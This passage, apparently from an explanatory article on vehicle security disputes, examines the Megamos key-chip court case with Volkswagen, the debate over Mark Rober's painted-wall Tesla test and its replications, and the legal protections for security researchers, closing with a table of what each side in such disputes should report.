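The judge recognized the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". That August, Verdult and colleagues gave their talk without its technical core. They also published a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash did not expose the paper's contents but would let them prove later what they had written by 2013.

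The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed, after long negotiations with Volkswagen. Verdult told Bloomberg, as quoted by Cluley, that the sentence contained "an explicit description of a component of the calculations on the chip". Removing it made the attack much harder to recreate.

Volkswagen had a reasonable case for some delay. It could not remotely update the chips in owners' keys, and a full description would have saved criminals a lot of work. The researchers could reply that the algorithm had been available for four years to anyone able to extract it. Secrecy also hurt owners, who were not told that anyone with a suitable reader could lock a key's memory against the 30-minute attack. Volkswagen could have told them this without publishing the algorithm.

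The evidence does not show whether the injunction prevented thefts. Connett (2015), in *Car-hacking scandal*, suggests that Volkswagen's firm stance was working, because thefts of its models had fallen by 44% between 2010 and 2014. The article's own figures show a fall from nearly 3,800 to 2,260, which is about 40%. More importantly, the court order covered only the last year and a half of that period. Crediting the order would call for evidence that thefts fell faster after June 2013 than before, and faster than thefts of cars without the chip.

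The thefts that police suspected were also still a problem. *VW spent two years hiding hacking exploits on its cars* (2015) reports that 42% of London vehicle thefts involved keyless methods. That figure covers many makes and techniques, so it does not measure Megamos thefts.

Removing one sentence was enough to settle the dispute in 2015, so the two sides might have found a similar compromise in 2013. But Volkswagen may have accepted the 2015 terms only because two more years had passed. The two sides settled, so no trial decided who was right.

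### Mark Rober's painted wall

A YouTube video from March 2025 led to a dispute over what software the car in it had been running. Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The car went through the wall, while a Lexus with lidar stopped. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* (George, 2025) later added several doubts about the video. Autopilot seemed to be off in parts of it, Rober had used several takes, and Luminar, which makes lidar and supplied the Lexus, had promoted the video.

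Tesla supporters claimed that Autopilot had never been on. Rober then released what he called the raw footage. Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) examined it and found that Autopilot switched off 17 frames before the impact. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* replied that the footage clearly shows Rober turning the system on, and that a crash within five seconds of Autopilot being on counts as an Autopilot crash.

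A short calculation shows how little the last 17 frames matter. If the video has 30 frames a second, they last 0.57 seconds. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s) the car covers about 10 metres in that time. To stop with hard braking at 8 m/s², it needs:

17.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 20 m

When Autopilot switched off, it had therefore already passed the last point at which it could have stopped the car, 20 metres from the wall. Even if the video ran at 24 frames a second, the car would have been only about 13 metres away by then. Readers need to know how long Autopilot had been on before the car reached the 20-metre point, and whether Rober was touching a pedal.

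Electrek went further and called the late switch-off a shady practice. It cited an NHTSA investigation of crashes into emergency vehicles, which found that Autopilot had stopped controlling the car, on average, less than one second before the first impact. This shows that the behaviour in the video was not unusual, but it doesn't prove that Tesla designed it to avoid blame, since software may also switch off in situations it cannot handle.

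The other main complaint was that Rober had tested the wrong product. He titled the video as a question about whether viewers could fool a self-driving car, but he used Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, rather than the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla North writes that he mentioned the difference only nine minutes into the video, and quotes a critic who said that FSD would probably have done much better. The criticism of the title is fair, and others could test the prediction about FSD.

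Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, did so within days. Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, describes the results:

| Vehicle | Computer | FSD version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Y | Hardware 3 | 12.5.4.2 | Did not detect the wall; the driver had to brake every time |
| Cybertruck | Hardware 4 | 13 (13.2.8, according to CBT News) | Stopped by itself every time |

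The critics were right about the Cybertruck but wrong about the Model Y, which failed Paul's test even with FSD on. The test cannot show why the Cybertruck did better, because it had a newer computer, newer software, and better cameras in different positions. Running the same software on both computers would help separate these explanations. Carscoops notes that Paul did not repeat Rober's tests with a mannequin or in the rain, which resemble real driving more than a painted wall does.

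The car's own records could have settled the argument over video frames if they showed when Autopilot was on. A similar dispute arose in 2022, when the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against FSD, released a video of a safety test. Fortune (2022) reports that Tesla's lawyers demanded the video's removal, relying on a claim by Electrek that FSD was "never engaged". The group responded with a sworn statement that FSD had been on. Electrek sided with Tesla in 2022 and against it in 2025, so an outlet's supposed loyalties are weaker evidence of whether the system was on than the car's log.

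### Legal protection for researchers

A company can threaten researchers with legal action even when their findings are correct. In the United States, copyright law forbids bypassing the digital locks that protect software, including the software in a person's own car. The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions. An exemption for security research on vehicles took effect in October 2016, and the Librarian renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2024. The current exemption runs until October 2027.

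The exemption covers good-faith research on a lawfully acquired car, or on a car whose owner has given permission. The researchers must work in a setting designed to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. The exemption does not let them distribute tools for bypassing software locks, and it does not protect them from other laws. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith research. A later administration can change that policy, and it does not stop a company from suing.

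Most sticker attacks do not need the exemption because they do not bypass a lock. The exemption matters more for break-ins like Keen's. Tesla's promise not to sue under copyright law also helps, but it covers only researchers Tesla has approved in advance.

Legal protection for security researchers varies across Europe. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets allows people to study and take apart a product they lawfully have, unless they are under a valid duty not to. But it also forbids using a secret that a person should have known someone else obtained unlawfully, so it might not have solved the problem in the Megamos case. Belgian law has gone further since 2023, letting people look for flaws in an organization's systems without permission, as long as they do only what is necessary, report promptly and do not publish without the consent of the national cybersecurity centre. Britain's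 Computer Misuse Act, as passed in 1990, contains no general exception for security research.

Researchers who test only their own car face less legal risk under hacking laws than those who look for flaws in a carmaker's servers, where they may reach other people's data. The law therefore gives the weakest protection to research on server flaws, which could affect a whole fleet.

### What settles a dispute

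The remote attack on the Jeep disproved the claim that an attacker needed a cable connected to the car. NHTSA then decided what Fiat Chrysler had to do, although the agency and the company disagreed about whether the flaw was a safety defect.

Repeating a test independently can correct both researchers and their critics, as happened with the rooftop tests and Paul's painted wall. Disputes can also fade after a company quietly fixes the problem, as when a newer Mobileye camera no longer misread McAfee's taped sign. Such a fix protects people who buy new cars, but owners of older cars must find out for themselves whether theirs are affected.

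No such event has settled Tesla's 2019 claim that drivers can easily override a swerve. Both sides could make their statements easier to check by reporting the following:

| Subject | A demonstration should report | A denial should report |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Model, computer and software version | Which versions are affected, and which version fixes the flaw |
| Access | Everything the attacker needed, separately for preparing the attack and for using it on a victim | Which step the company thinks an attacker could not take, and how it tested this |
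| Conditions | Speed, distance, light and weather | Which condition is unrealistic, and what happens without it |
| Attempts | Every run, including failures and runs with no attack | The company's own runs under the same conditions |
| Effect | How the car moved, with unedited video and the driver's display in view | Logs that show which system was on and what it did |
| Driver | What the driver knew beforehand, and when they reacted | Measured reactions of drivers who did not expect the error |
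| Interests | Who paid, and who sells a related product | What the company will not release, and why |

Some of this information has to stay private until cars are safe. But a laboratory can report how often a sticker worked without publishing its exact pattern, and a company can name the software version that contains the fix without releasing its source code. The public advisory on the tyre-sensor attack named the fixed version in a single line, and any Tesla owner can compare it with the version number on the car's screen.
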